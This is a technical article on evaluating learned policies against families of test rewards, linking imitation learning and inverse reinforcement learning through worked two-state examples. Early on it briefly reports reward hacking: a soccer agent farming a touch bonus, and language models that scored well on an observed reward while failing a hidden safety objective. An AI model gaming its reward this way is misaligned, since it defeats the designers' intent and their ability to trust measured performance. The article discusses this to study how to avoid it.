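# Judging a learned policy by a family of test rewards: inverse reinforcement learning and the identification of behaviour

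## What does it mean to judge a policy by a family of test rewards?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each step the program observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training favours behaviour that collects more reward over time. The result is a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Usually a designer writes one reward function, and the desired behaviour is whatever maximises it.

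A designer can instead specify behaviour with many reward functions that serve as tests, none of which the policy has to maximise. A policy is acceptable if its score on each of them matches an expert's, is at least as high as the expert's, or falls within a target range.

The main reason to judge a policy by a family of rewards is that a single hand-written reward is easy to get wrong. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball. The designer means the bonus as a hint, but the agent may learn to keep touching the ball and moving away, without trying to win. A reward for driving is even harder to write. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) note that a highway driver has to balance following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb, a mild preference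 for the middle lane and not changing lanes too often, among other things. A reward function must give each of these an exact weight, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could specify the weights with confidence, even though they could both drive.

Leaving something out of the reward can be worse than weighting it badly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that if a reward depends on only some of the features that matter, then under certain assumptions optimising it can produce a policy that is arbitrarily bad under a reward that includes them all. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a milder version in current systems. Its experiments tested frontier language models in small grid environments originally built to study safety in reinforcement learning.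 Without any training on the task, the models scored high on the observed reward and did worse on a hidden safety objective. The hidden objective is in effect a second test, and without it the experimenters would not have seen the failure.

One remedy is to show the desired behaviour instead of describing it, but a demonstration does not show which reward the demonstrator had in mind. Ng and Russell set out the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They used the term "degeneracy" for the existence of a large set of reward functions that make the observed policy optimal. Arora and Doshi point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that this set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because all policies are equally good under it.

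A family of test rewards lets us judge a policy without knowing which reward the expert was optimising. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Of Moments and Matching* that if a learner matches the expert, in expectation, on every function in a class, and the class contains the expert's own objective, then the learner must perform as well as the expert on that objective. The argument depends mainly on the class containing the objective, so much of the difficulty shifts from writing one reward to choosing the class.

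### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP normally also has a reward function. When the reward is unknown, or when there are several, it is convenient to leave it out, and Abbeel and Ng write MDP\R for an MDP without a reward function.

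A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. Following it produces a run: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A Markov reward f assigns a number f(s,a) to each pair of state and action, and the return of a run is the discounted sum

f(s₀,a₀) + γ f(s₁,a₁) + γ² f(s₂,a₂) + …

With γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts half and a reward two steps away counts a quarter. The policy's score on f, written J_f(π), is its expected return, averaged over the randomness in the starting state, the policy and the transitions.

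Some works let the reward depend on the next state as well. Skalse and Abate explain that this adds little, because replacing the reward for each state and action with its average over the possible next states leaves every policy's score unchanged. This holds only for the transition rule used to compute the average, so the replacement may not preserve scores when a policy moves to a new environment.

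The score has a second form, and most of the theory uses it. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state:

μ_π(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

To get from one form to the other, write the expected reward at time t as a sum over state-action pairs, each weighted by its probability at that time. Then collect the terms that belong to the same pair. Since f(s,a) does not change with time, it comes out in front:

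J_f(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ f(s,a) · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) = Σₛ,ₐ f(s,a) μ_π(s,a).

So the score is linear in the occupancy measure μ_π, with the reward supplying the weights. The policy affects the score only through μ_π, which does not depend on the reward. Doubling a reward therefore doubles every score, and the score on a sum of two rewards is the sum of the two scores. The entries of μ_π here sum to 1/(1−γ), whereas Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, multiplies them by 1−γ to make the measure a probability distribution.

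*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that the score is not linear in the policy itself. It also notes that several policies can share one occupancy measure. This happens when the policies differ only in states they never reach.

### Tests, families and score vectors

A test reward is a reward function that someone uses to measure a policy, whether or not anyone wants a policy that maximises it. For example, the number of lane changes is a good test of driving, although a driver who changed lanes as often as possible would be dangerous. A test family is the set of test rewards used to judge a policy, and the score vector lists the policy's score on each of them. The criterion the scores must meet for the policy to pass is a separate choice.

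Often the family is a finite list of features φ₁, …, φₖ, each a function of the state and perhaps the action, such as whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng call the vector of the policy's scores on these features its feature expectations. They consider rewards of the form w₁φ₁ + … + wₖφₖ, with unknown weights. Because these rewards are linear in the features, the policy's score on any of them is the same weighted sum of its k feature scores, so k numbers determine its score on infinitely many rewards. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies this to imitation. If a policy has the same expected feature counts as a demonstrator who is optimising some reward of this kind, it earns the same return as the demonstrator on that reward, whatever the weights are.

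The names for these objects vary. Swamy and colleagues use a class of reward functions and call the scores moments. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) uses the term "discriminator class", and *MobILE* (2021) has a class of functions, called discriminators, that stand in for a cost the learner does not know. "Discriminator" comes from methods that set up a game in which one player picks the policy and the other picks the test on which the policy and the expert differ most. The largest difference over the family is an integral probability metric (IPM). For finite lists of features, Arora and Doshi use "expected feature count" and mention "successor feature" as another term.

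*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related problem, in which the family is an "uncertainty set" of plausible rewards around a base reward. The policy should maximise its worst-case return over this set, and it is not compared with an expert.

### A two-state example

We can work all of this out by hand in a very small MDP. It has two states, 1 and 2, and two deterministic actions, "stay" and "switch", which keep the current state or move to the other one. The discount is 0.5 and every run starts in state 1. Two numbers define a policy, the probability p of switching in state 1 and the probability q of switching in state 2.

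Let x be the discounted time in state 1 and y the discounted time in state 2. The discounts 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 2, so x + y = 2. The start contributes 1 to x. Every later visit to state 1 follows either a "stay" in state 1 or a "switch" in state 2, one step earlier, so it carries half the weight of that earlier step:

x = 1 + ½(1−p)x + ½qy.

Putting y = 2 − x and solving gives

x = 2(1+q)/(1+p+q) and y = 2p/(1+p+q).

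The occupancy measure has four entries, one for each action in each state. In state 1, the discounted totals are px for switching and (1−p)x for staying. In state 2, they are qy for switching and (1−q)y for staying.

The first test, "time in state 1", gives a reward of 1 at every step in state 1, whatever the action, so the score is x. The second, "number of switches", gives a reward of 1 for every switch in either state, so the score is px + qy. The table gives both scores for four policies. The "one-way" policy, with p = 0.5 and q = 0, leaves state 1 with probability 0.5 at each step and never comes back.

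| Policy | μ(1, stay) | μ(1, switch) | μ(2, stay) | μ(2, switch) | Time in state 1 | Number of switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay (p = 0, q = 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always switch (p = 1, q = 1) | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| One-way (p = 0.5, q = 0) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Coin toss everywhere (p = 0.5, q = 0.5) | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/2 | 1 |

"Always switch" moves between the states forever, while "one-way" eventually settles in state 2. Yet the discounted time in state 1 is 4/3 for both, so a test that rewards only time in state 1 can't distinguish them from each other or from any other policy on the line q = 2p − 1 that joins them. A test that counts switches can tell the two apart, because the discounted count is 2 for "always switch" and 2/3 for "one-way".

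The table also illustrates linearity. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once, before the run begins, to choose between "always stay" and "always switch", and then follows that policy throughout. Abbeel and Ng use mixtures of this kind. The mixture's scores are the averages of the two policies' scores, which are 5/3 for time in state 1 and 1 for switches. Averaging the action probabilities state by state instead gives the "coin toss everywhere" policy, which also scores 1 on switches but only 3/2 on time in state 1. Different policies can also share an occupancy measure. Any policy with p = 0 never leaves state 1, so its entries in the table are the same for every value of q.

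The forum post *Goal completion* works through the same kind of failure in a larger setting. A rocket must dock at a space station, and hard acceleration makes its passengers uncomfortable, so the expert accelerates gently. Suppose the features measure time spent docked and time elapsed, but not acceleration. A rocket that accelerates hard docks three turns sooner, which raises its discounted docked time by a factor of 1/γ³. Now consider a policy that chooses at random at the start, accelerating hard to the station with probability γ³ and otherwise never docking. Its expected features exactly match the expert's. The post argues that watching the expert from many more starting positions would not help, because the features would still omit acceleration. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) makes the general point that several policies can reach the same expected feature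 counts.

### Neighbouring problems

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In Arora and Doshi's formulation, the input is an MDP without a reward, plus an expert's policy or a set of recorded runs, and the output is the reward that best explains that behaviour. Economists have long studied a version of this problem as "dynamic discrete choice". Kang proves that the standard dynamic discrete choice model and entropy-regularised IRL are the same when their constants agree.

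Inverse optimal control is the control-theory form of the problem, where the task is to find a cost function for which a given control law is optimal. Arora and Doshi instead use the name for methods that output the expert's map from states to actions, which most people would now call imitation.

Imitation learning, also called "apprenticeship learning" or "learning from demonstration", aims to find a policy that behaves like an expert. Swamy and colleagues define it as reducing some divergence between the learner's behaviour and the expert's. The goal is the policy, though a method may also estimate a reward along the way. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, for example, repeatedly estimates a reward, but its guarantee depends only on matching the expert's feature expectations, and the estimates may never agree with the expert's true reward.

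Potential shaping changes the reward in a way that shifts every policy's score by the same amount. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Over a run, the γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the discounted −Φ(s₁) from the second, and so on, so for a bounded potential only −Φ(s₀) remains. Liu and colleagues state as a lemma that every policy's score shifts by minus the average potential of the starting state. If the soccer agent's bonus had taken this form, the agent would have gained nothing extra by touching the ball repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the construction in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the MDP, any other change to the reward apart from positive rescaling may lead to suboptimal policies.

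This means that some tests in a family are useless, however elaborate they look. In the two-state example, let Φ be 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The resulting reward is 0 for staying in state 1, 0.5 for switching out of it, −0.5 for staying in state 2 and −1 for switching back. "Always switch" scores 0.5 × 4/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 0, and "One-way" scores 0.5 × 2/3 − 0.5 × 2/3 = 0. Every other policy also scores 0, so adding this test to a family lengthens the score vector without helping to distinguish between policies.

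## What counts as passing the tests?

The designer also has to decide which score vectors are acceptable. A policy might be required to match the expert's scores, do at least as well as the expert, or have a score vector in a target set. The same policy can pass one of these criteria and fail another, even when the tests are the same.

### Matching the expert

Let F be the test family and π_E the expert's policy. A policy π matches the expert if J_f(π) = J_f(π_E) for every test f in F. Learned policies rarely achieve exact equality, so it helps to measure the largest gap on any test:

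d_F(π, π_E) = sup_{f∈F} |J_f(π) − J_f(π_E)|.

Here "sup" means the least upper bound, which is the largest value when the family is finite. The quantity d_F(π, π_E) is the integral probability metric (IPM), and exact matching means it is zero. A designer who accepts approximate matching picks a tolerance ε and requires d_F(π, π_E) ≤ ε.

The name comes from Müller (1997). *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions* studies the same quantity for probability distributions, with averages of f in place of scores. Its results carry over to policies because an occupancy measure multiplied by 1−γ is a probability distribution. One of its examples is the Kolmogorov metric, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. Each test for this metric checks whether a random number is at least t, and there is one test for every threshold t. Müller points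 out that d_F is a true metric only if the class distinguishes every pair of different distributions. For example, if "time in state 1" is the only test, "always switch" and "one-way" are at distance zero.

We can add some tests to the family without changing any distance. Take g = a₁f₁ + … + aₖfₖ + c, where the sizes |aᵢ| add up to at most 1 and c is a constant. The constant shifts every policy's score equally, so it cancels. The gap on g is at most |a₁| times the gap on f₁, plus |a₂| times the gap on f₂, and so on, which can't exceed the largest gap already in the family. Müller proves that adding any test other than these combinations and their limits changes some distance. The signs of the aᵢ don't matter, but the scale of a test does. Measuring a car's following distance in feet instead of metres roughly triples the gap on that test, so under approximate matching the choice of units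 gives some tests more influence than others.

If the expert's unknown reward r is in F, the definition gives |J_r(π) − J_r(π_E)| ≤ d_F(π, π_E). The shortfall J_r(π_E) − J_r(π), which Swamy and colleagues call the "imitation gap", is therefore at most d_F(π, π_E). The inequality also limits how far the learner can exceed the expert, so a policy that closely matches a mediocre expert will be mediocre too.

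In some settings this limit is useful. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, wanted to choose a reward for medical decisions, such as when to wean a patient from a mechanical ventilator. They had only records of past treatment, and they assumed that the clinicians had acted reasonably but with biases. Write V for the score of a policy trained on a candidate reward and V_b for the clinicians' score on the same reward. The candidate passes if

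V_b/(1+ε) ≤ V ≤ V_b/(1−ε).

With ε = 0.1 and a positive V_b, the new policy must score between about 0.91 and 1.11 times what the clinicians scored. Prasad and colleagues made the condition two-sided to guard against straying from past practice, without assuming that past practice was optimal. They think that if a reward leads to behaviour very unlike the clinicians', the designer most likely left out an important constraint. The number of rewards that pass depends heavily on the tolerance ε. In a simple two-dimensional map, half of the candidate rewards passed when ε was 17 or more, but only the reward used to produce the demonstrations passed when ε was 1.

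### Doing at least as well on every test

The one-sided criterion is

J_f(π) ≥ J_f(π_E) for every f in F.

Equivalently, the largest shortfall, sup_{f∈F} [J_f(π_E) − J_f(π)], is at most zero. The formula has no absolute value, so the policy is not penalized for scoring higher than the expert.

Müller (1997), in *Stochastic Orders Generated by Integrals*, studied this relation for probability distributions. A distribution Q ranks at least as high as P if every function in the class has at least as high an average under Q as under P. In the best-known case, the class is all bounded increasing functions. If P and Q are lotteries over money and Q ranks at least as high, anyone who prefers more money to less should be willing to swap P for Q, however much they value each extra pound. The threshold tests of the Kolmogorov metric generate this order too, so one family can define both a distance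 and a ranking.

The ranking is usually incomplete. In the two-state example, "always stay" spends more time in state 1 than "one-way" but switches less, so if the family includes both tests, neither policy is at least as good as the other. Müller calls the relation a pre-order because two different policies can also tie on every test. It becomes a partial order only when the family can distinguish any two distributions.

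A small number of tests can settle infinitely many comparisons. Suppose π does at least as well as the expert on f₁, …, fₖ. Multiply each inequality by a weight aᵢ ≥ 0 and add them up:

a₁J_{f₁}(π) + … + aₖJ_{fₖ}(π) ≥ a₁J_{f₁}(π_E) + … + aₖJ_{fₖ}(π_E).

So π also does at least as well on every reward of the form a₁f₁ + … + aₖfₖ with non-negative weights. If the designer knows that the true reward has this form, they don't need to know the weights. Müller proves that for distributions in general, these combinations, together with constants and limits, are the only tests that can be added to the family without changing the order. In a fixed MDP, a few more can be added because policies cannot produce every distribution. For example, a potential-shaping test gives every policy the same score, so adding it doesn't change the order.

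The two-state example shows how much the criteria can differ. Suppose the expert is "one-way", with p = 0.5 and q = 0. The last two columns of the table apply the one-sided criterion first with the switch count as the reward, and then with its negative.

| Policy | Time in state 1 | Number of switches | Largest gap from the expert | At least as good, if switches are good | At least as good, if switches are bad |
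|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | No | Yes |
| Always switch | 4/3 | 2 | 4/3 | Yes | No |
| One-way (the expert) | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Coin toss everywhere | 3/2 | 1 | 1/3 | Yes | No |

"Always switch" spends as much time in state 1 as the expert and makes three times as many switches. It therefore passes the one-sided criterion when switches are good, although it matches the expert less closely than any other policy in the table. If switches are bad, "always switch" fails and "always stay" passes.

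### Surpassing an expert requires signs

If F contains −f whenever it contains f, then a policy that does at least as well as the expert on every test must match the expert on all of them, because scoring higher on f means scoring lower on −f.

To prove this, recall that scores are linear in the reward, so J_{−f}(π) = −J_f(π). Now suppose π does at least as well as the expert on both f and −f:

J_f(π) ≥ J_f(π_E) and −J_f(π) ≥ −J_f(π_E).

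The second inequality gives J_f(π) ≤ J_f(π_E), so the two scores are equal. The same argument works for every f in F, so π matches the expert on the whole family. Conversely, equal scores satisfy both inequalities.

In the two-state example, adding the negative of each test forces the time in state 1 to equal 4/3 and the number of switches to equal 2/3. The time condition gives q = 2p − 1, and the switch condition then gives 2p + q = 1. The only solution is p = 0.5 and q = 0, which is the expert's policy.

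Swamy and colleagues assume that all their classes are closed under negation. The assumption suits imitation of an expert with an unknown reward, where the learner can't know whether a higher or lower score on a test is better. It also lets them drop the absolute value from the IPM, because a surplus on one test is a shortfall on its negation, which the family also contains. Many natural classes have this property. Weighted sums of features have it if the weights can take either sign, and so do neural networks with a linear final layer, because reversing the signs in that layer reverses the sign of the output.

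The collapse can happen even when no test is the negative of another. Suppose a road has three lanes and each test rewards time spent in one of them. The car is always in exactly one lane, so the three scores add up to 1/(1−γ) for every policy. A policy that scores higher than the expert on one test must score lower on another, so a policy that does at least as well on all three must match the expert on all three. Müller's result on combinations gives the same answer, because minus the left-lane test equals the middle-lane test plus the right-lane test minus 1. More generally, the collapse occurs whenever a weighted sum of the tests, with strictly positive weights, gives every policy the same score. A family with one test for each state-action pair always has this property.

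Requiring a policy to do at least as well as the expert on every test may amount to requiring imitation. A designer who wants the policy to surpass the expert has to leave out some tests and know, for each remaining test, whether a higher score is better.

### Landing in a target set

A target set removes the need for an expert. The designer chooses tests f₁, …, fₖ and a set C of acceptable score vectors, and a policy passes if

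(J_{f₁}(π), …, J_{fₖ}(π)) ∈ C.

Both expert-based criteria are special cases when the family is finite. For matching, C contains only the expert's score vector. For "at least as good", C contains every vector that is at least as large as the expert's in each entry.

Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, studied this problem for convex sets, meaning sets that contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. They call the scores "long-term measurements". In their grid-world example, these are the distance travelled, whether the agent hits a rock, and visits to each location. The agent has to keep its path short and its probability of hitting a rock low, while spreading its visits almost evenly over the grid. Earlier methods put a separate limit on each measurement, which is enough for safety limits. Evenness needs a more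 general convex set because it depends on all the visit counts together.

A mixture's scores are averages of its policies' scores, so if the target is convex, any mixture of passing policies also passes. The target "either no switches or two" isn't convex. "Always stay" makes no switches and "always switch" makes two, so both pass, but an even mixture of them fails because it makes one switch on average.

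Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, go further in separating tests from goals. Their "evaluation metrics" are relevant to the task, but nobody has to want more of them. The user gives the agent an "aspiration set", a convex region with flat sides, and the agent fulfils the aspiration if its expected totals lie in that region. One of their examples is buying ten oranges or apples for at most one euro each. With o oranges, a apples and a total cost of c euros, the aspiration set is

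{(o, a, c) : o, a ≥ 0; c ≤ o + a = 10}.

Eight apples are too few and twelve are too many, so both fail. Many policies can usually fulfil the same aspiration, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom to favour cautious actions, hoping to avoid the extreme behaviour that can come from maximising a badly chosen reward.

The set puts no lower limit on cost, so a shopper who steals ten apples passes unless another metric records the theft. It also constrains only averages. A shopper who buys twenty apples for twenty euros half of the time, and nothing otherwise, fulfils the aspiration without ever coming home with ten. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes valuing the average result over many runs from valuing each run separately. A commuter may care only about average cost and comfort over a year, whereas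 a patient cares about the outcome of one treatment. All the criteria in this section use expected scores, so they are better suited to cases like the commuter's.

Dima and colleagues compare their approach with several agents that other researchers designed to aim for something other than a maximum. A decision transformer aims for one chosen value of the return. A quantilizer draws a random action from the top few per cent of a base distribution, ranked by expected return. Both depend on a single number, which Dima and colleagues consider too restrictive for many tasks. An active inference agent aims for a probability distribution over its observations, which they consider too broad to study easily. Aspiration sets fall between a single number and a full distribution.

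A designer who picks target values may also pick ones that no policy can reach. Dima and colleagues prove that in a finite MDP that never returns to a state, the achievable score vectors are exactly the mixtures of the deterministic policies' score vectors. The same reasoning applies to the discounted two-state example. Its deterministic policies have three distinct score vectors: (2, 0) for "always stay", (4/3, 2) for "always switch" and (1, 1) for switching once and then staying in state 2. The achievable scores therefore fill the triangle with these corners.

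Suppose the target is at least 2 units of time in state 1 and at least 1 switch. No point of the triangle satisfies both conditions, because any switch reduces the time in state 1. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers such cases by having the learner get as close to the target set as it can in straight-line distance. Here the closest achievable scores are (1.7, 0.9), at a distance of about 0.32. A policy reaches them by choosing "always switch" with probability 0.45 before the run and "always stay" otherwise. Straight-line distance weights a missing unit of time and a missing switch equally, so the answer again depends on the designer's choice of units.

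### What the designer has to supply

Each criterion requires different knowledge. For matching, the designer needs an expert, or enough recordings to estimate the expert's scores, but does not have to say whether a high score is good. "At least as good" requires an expert and the correct sign for every test. A target set requires numerical values and some idea of which values are achievable, but the designer can take the values from regulations or the task itself instead of a demonstration.

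Multi-objective reinforcement learning also starts from a vector of scores, but there each score is an objective that the user wants to increase. Hayes and colleagues say that one policy "Pareto dominates" another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. This is the "at least as good" comparison with one strict inequality added, and it compares candidate policies with each other, so no expert is needed. Many policies usually remain undominated. A common way to choose among them is to maximise a weighted sum,

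w₁J_{f₁}(π) + … + wₖJ_{fₖ}(π),

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. The designer now has to supply an exact exchange rate between every pair of tests.

A weighted sum lets a good score on one test make up for a bad score on another. With equal weights on time in state 1 and the number of switches, "always stay" scores (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and the one-way expert also scores (4/3 + 2/3)/2 = 1, even though "always stay" never switches. "Always stay" fails under matching, and also under "at least as good" when more switches count as better.

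Hayes and colleagues also argue that weights are a poor way to ask for a particular outcome. An engineer who wants twice as much electricity from a power system can't get it just by doubling the reward for power, because outcomes need not change in proportion to the weights. In practice the engineer guesses weights, looks at the resulting policy and tries again. Hayes and colleagues object that this leaves the engineer to make trade-offs that belong to the people affected, such as a government deciding how to manage a reservoir.

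The two-state example has the same problem in an extreme form. If time in state 1 has weight w and switches have weight 1 − w, "always stay" scores 2w and "always switch" scores 2 − 2w/3. The best policy is therefore "always switch", with two switches, when w is below 3/4, and "always stay", with none, when w is above 3/4. At w = 3/4 the two tie, along with every mixture of them, so a designer who wants about one switch can't get it reliably by adjusting w. "Coin toss everywhere" makes exactly one switch and is never optimal for any w, but it passes if the target set is 0.9 to 1.1 switches.

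## How is matching a test family related to inverse reinforcement learning?

Matching a test family and IRL are two forms of the same problem, which involves choosing both a policy and a reward. Matching chooses the policy first and produces that as its result, whereas IRL starts with the reward and produces that instead.

Suppose a learner picks a policy π and a tester picks a test f from the family F. The tester wants the expert's lead, J_f(π_E) − J_f(π), to be as large as possible, and the learner wants it to be small. If the learner has to commit first, it prepares for the worst test and solves

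min_π max_{f∈F} [J_f(π_E) − J_f(π)].

When F is closed under negation, the inner maximum is the distance d_F(π, π_E), so this is the matching problem. If the tester commits first, the order reverses:

max_{f∈F} min_π [J_f(π_E) − J_f(π)].

Once f is fixed, the learner's best reply is the policy that scores highest on f. The quantity in brackets is then the negative of the expert's shortfall from the optimum, so the tester looks for the reward that makes this shortfall smallest, which is what IRL does.

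Swamy and colleagues note that both orders give the same value if the family is convex and compact and the learner can randomise between policies. Two problems related in this way are duals of each other. The value is zero when the learner can reproduce the expert's policy. However, the reward that is zero everywhere also achieves this value, so a working method needs a way to avoid this trivial answer.

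### Abbeel and Ng's loop

Abbeel and Ng play the game in rounds. Their family contains every reward w₁φ₁ + … + wₖφₖ whose weight vector w has length at most 1. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and then repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights for which the expert's score exceeds the score of every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
2. Stop if t is at most the tolerance ε.
3. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find an optimal policy for the reward with these weights, and add it to the list.

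Step 1 is the IRL step because it finds a candidate reward under which the expert beats every policy on the list so far. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, does the same calculation to separate two groups of points. Here one group contains only the expert's score vector, and the other contains the score vectors of the listed policies.

In the two-state example, the expert is "one-way", which spends 4/3 units of time in state 1 and makes 2/3 of a switch, so it scores (4/3, 2/3). The list starts with "always stay", which scores (2, 0). The expert spends less time in state 1 and switches more, so the best separating weights are −0.71 on time and 0.71 on switches, with a margin of 0.94. "Always switch" is optimal for this reward and is added to the list with scores (4/3, 2). The weights that best separate the expert from both policies are now −0.95 and −0.32, with a margin of 0.42.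 The optimal policy for these weights switches once and then stays in state 2. It scores (1, 1) and is also added to the list. The scores of the three listed policies are the corners of the triangle of achievable scores, so no weights can separate the expert from all three, and the loop stops.

The last step is to mix the policies on the list so that the mixture's scores come as close as possible to the expert's. Choosing "always stay" with probability 1/3 and "switch once" with probability 2/3 gives scores of exactly (4/3, 2/3).

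The weight on switches was positive in the first round and negative in the second, so it would be a mistake to read either reward as the expert's motive. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the "reward" in this algorithm as a classifier. One component learns to distinguish the expert from the policies found so far, and another searches for a policy that the classifier will label as the expert's.

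As with any family, the largest gap between the learner's and the expert's scores limits the loss on a true reward in the family. Write J_φ(π) for the vector of the policy's k feature scores. The gap on a reward w·φ is |w·(J_φ(π) − J_φ(π_E))|, and because w has length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes this at most the straight-line distance ‖J_φ(π) − J_φ(π_E)‖. Bringing that distance down to ε therefore limits the loss to ε. Nothing here requires the expert to be optimal. If the true reward is not exactly linear in the features, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest error of the linear approximation. Abbeel and Ng also prove that the loop stops after a number of rounds of order

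k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)).

### Beating the expert when the signs are known

Matching also keeps the learner from doing much better than the expert. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, changed the game to remove this limit. They assume that the designer knows the sign of each feature, so that more of it is better when everything else is equal. The unknown weights are then non-negative, and Syed and Schapire scale them to add up to 1. The learner chooses a mixture of policies ψ to achieve

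v\* = max_ψ min_w w·(J_φ(ψ) − J_φ(π_E)).

The worst case for the learner is when all the weight is on the feature where its surplus over the expert is smallest. So v\* is the largest surplus that the learner can guarantee on every feature at once.

The value of the game, v\*, can't be negative. It stays the same if the tester chooses w first, and for every w some deterministic policy is optimal for the reward w·φ, so it scores at least as high as the expert. If v\* is positive, the learner beats the expert by at least v\* whatever the true weights are.

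In the two-state example, suppose time in state 1 and switches are both good. A fair coin toss between "always stay" and "always switch" scores (5/3, 1), a surplus of 1/3 on each test over the expert's (4/3, 2/3). No policy can beat the expert by more than 1/3 on both tests, because with weights of 3/4 on time and 1/4 on switches, the highest achievable score is 3/2 and the expert scores 7/6. So v\* = 1/3. If the designer instead declares switches bad, the same demonstrations lead to "always stay", with a surplus of 2/3 on each test.

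Syed and Schapire approximate the solution with multiplicative weights, a general method for playing large games. All features start with equal weight. In each round the algorithm finds an optimal policy for the current weighted reward and calculates its surplus on each feature. It then multiplies each feature's weight by a factor that shrinks as the surplus grows, so the features on which the policy lags behind count for more in later rounds. The final mixture gives every round's policy the same probability.

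With equal weights in the example, "always switch" is optimal. It has a surplus of 4/3 on switches and none on time, so weight moves from switches to time. Once time has more than 3/4 of the weight, "always stay" becomes optimal, and its shortfall on switches moves weight back to switches. Over many rounds the two policies occur about equally often, which gives the coin toss.

With exact calculations and enough demonstrations, the final mixture's score on the true reward is at least the expert's score plus v\* − ε. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k in Abbeel and Ng's bound. When the expert in a driving simulator tried to hit other cars, the algorithm learned a policy that hit none. The method also works without an expert if the expert's scores are set to zero, in which case it produces the policy with the best worst-case score.

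If the designer adds the negation of every feature, v\* falls to zero and the learner returns to matching the expert. Syed and Schapire recommend including both a feature and its negation when the feature's sign is uncertain.

### Maximum entropy turns tests into a reward

Matching often leaves many policies to choose from. If the only test counts switches and the expert makes 2/3 of a switch on average, "one-way" passes, but so does a policy that switches with probability 1/3 in each state. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing the most random policy that still matches, and Ziebart and colleagues extended the method in 2010 to environments with random transitions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions a justification from game theory, which is that choosing the distribution with the highest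 entropy minimises the expected logarithmic prediction loss when an adversary may pick any true distribution consistent with the data.

The measure of randomness is the causal entropy,

H(π) = E_π[Σₜ γᵗ (−log π(aₜ|sₜ))],

and the problem is to maximise H(π) subject to J_φᵢ(π) = J_φᵢ(π_E) for every feature φᵢ. The standard way to handle such constraints is to give each one a price θᵢ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and add the priced gaps to the objective:

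L(π, θ) = H(π) + Σᵢ θᵢ [J_φᵢ(π) − J_φᵢ(π_E)].

Scores are linear in the reward, so Σᵢ θᵢ J_φᵢ(π) is the policy's score on the single reward r_θ = Σᵢ θᵢφᵢ, whose weights θᵢ are the multipliers on the matching constraints. The expert's term in L doesn't depend on π, so for fixed θ, maximising L over π means maximising J_{r_θ}(π) + H(π), which is ordinary reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness.

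We can find the best policy one state at a time. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return, including later entropy bonuses, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The policy in state s maximises Σₐ π(a|s)[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)] with probabilities that add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each action equal to a common constant makes Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) the same for all actions. Therefore

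π_θ(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) and Q(s,a) = r_θ(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)].

This is the "softmax" rule, under which better actions are more likely but no action has probability zero.

The algorithm chooses θ by minimising g(θ), the maximum of L over policies. The derivative of g with respect to θᵢ is J_φᵢ(π_θ) − J_φᵢ(π_E), the learner's score on feature i minus the expert's. The algorithm therefore lowers the weight of a feature on which the learner scores higher than the expert and raises the weight of one on which it scores lower. At a minimum all the derivatives are zero, so the learner matches the expert's score on every feature.

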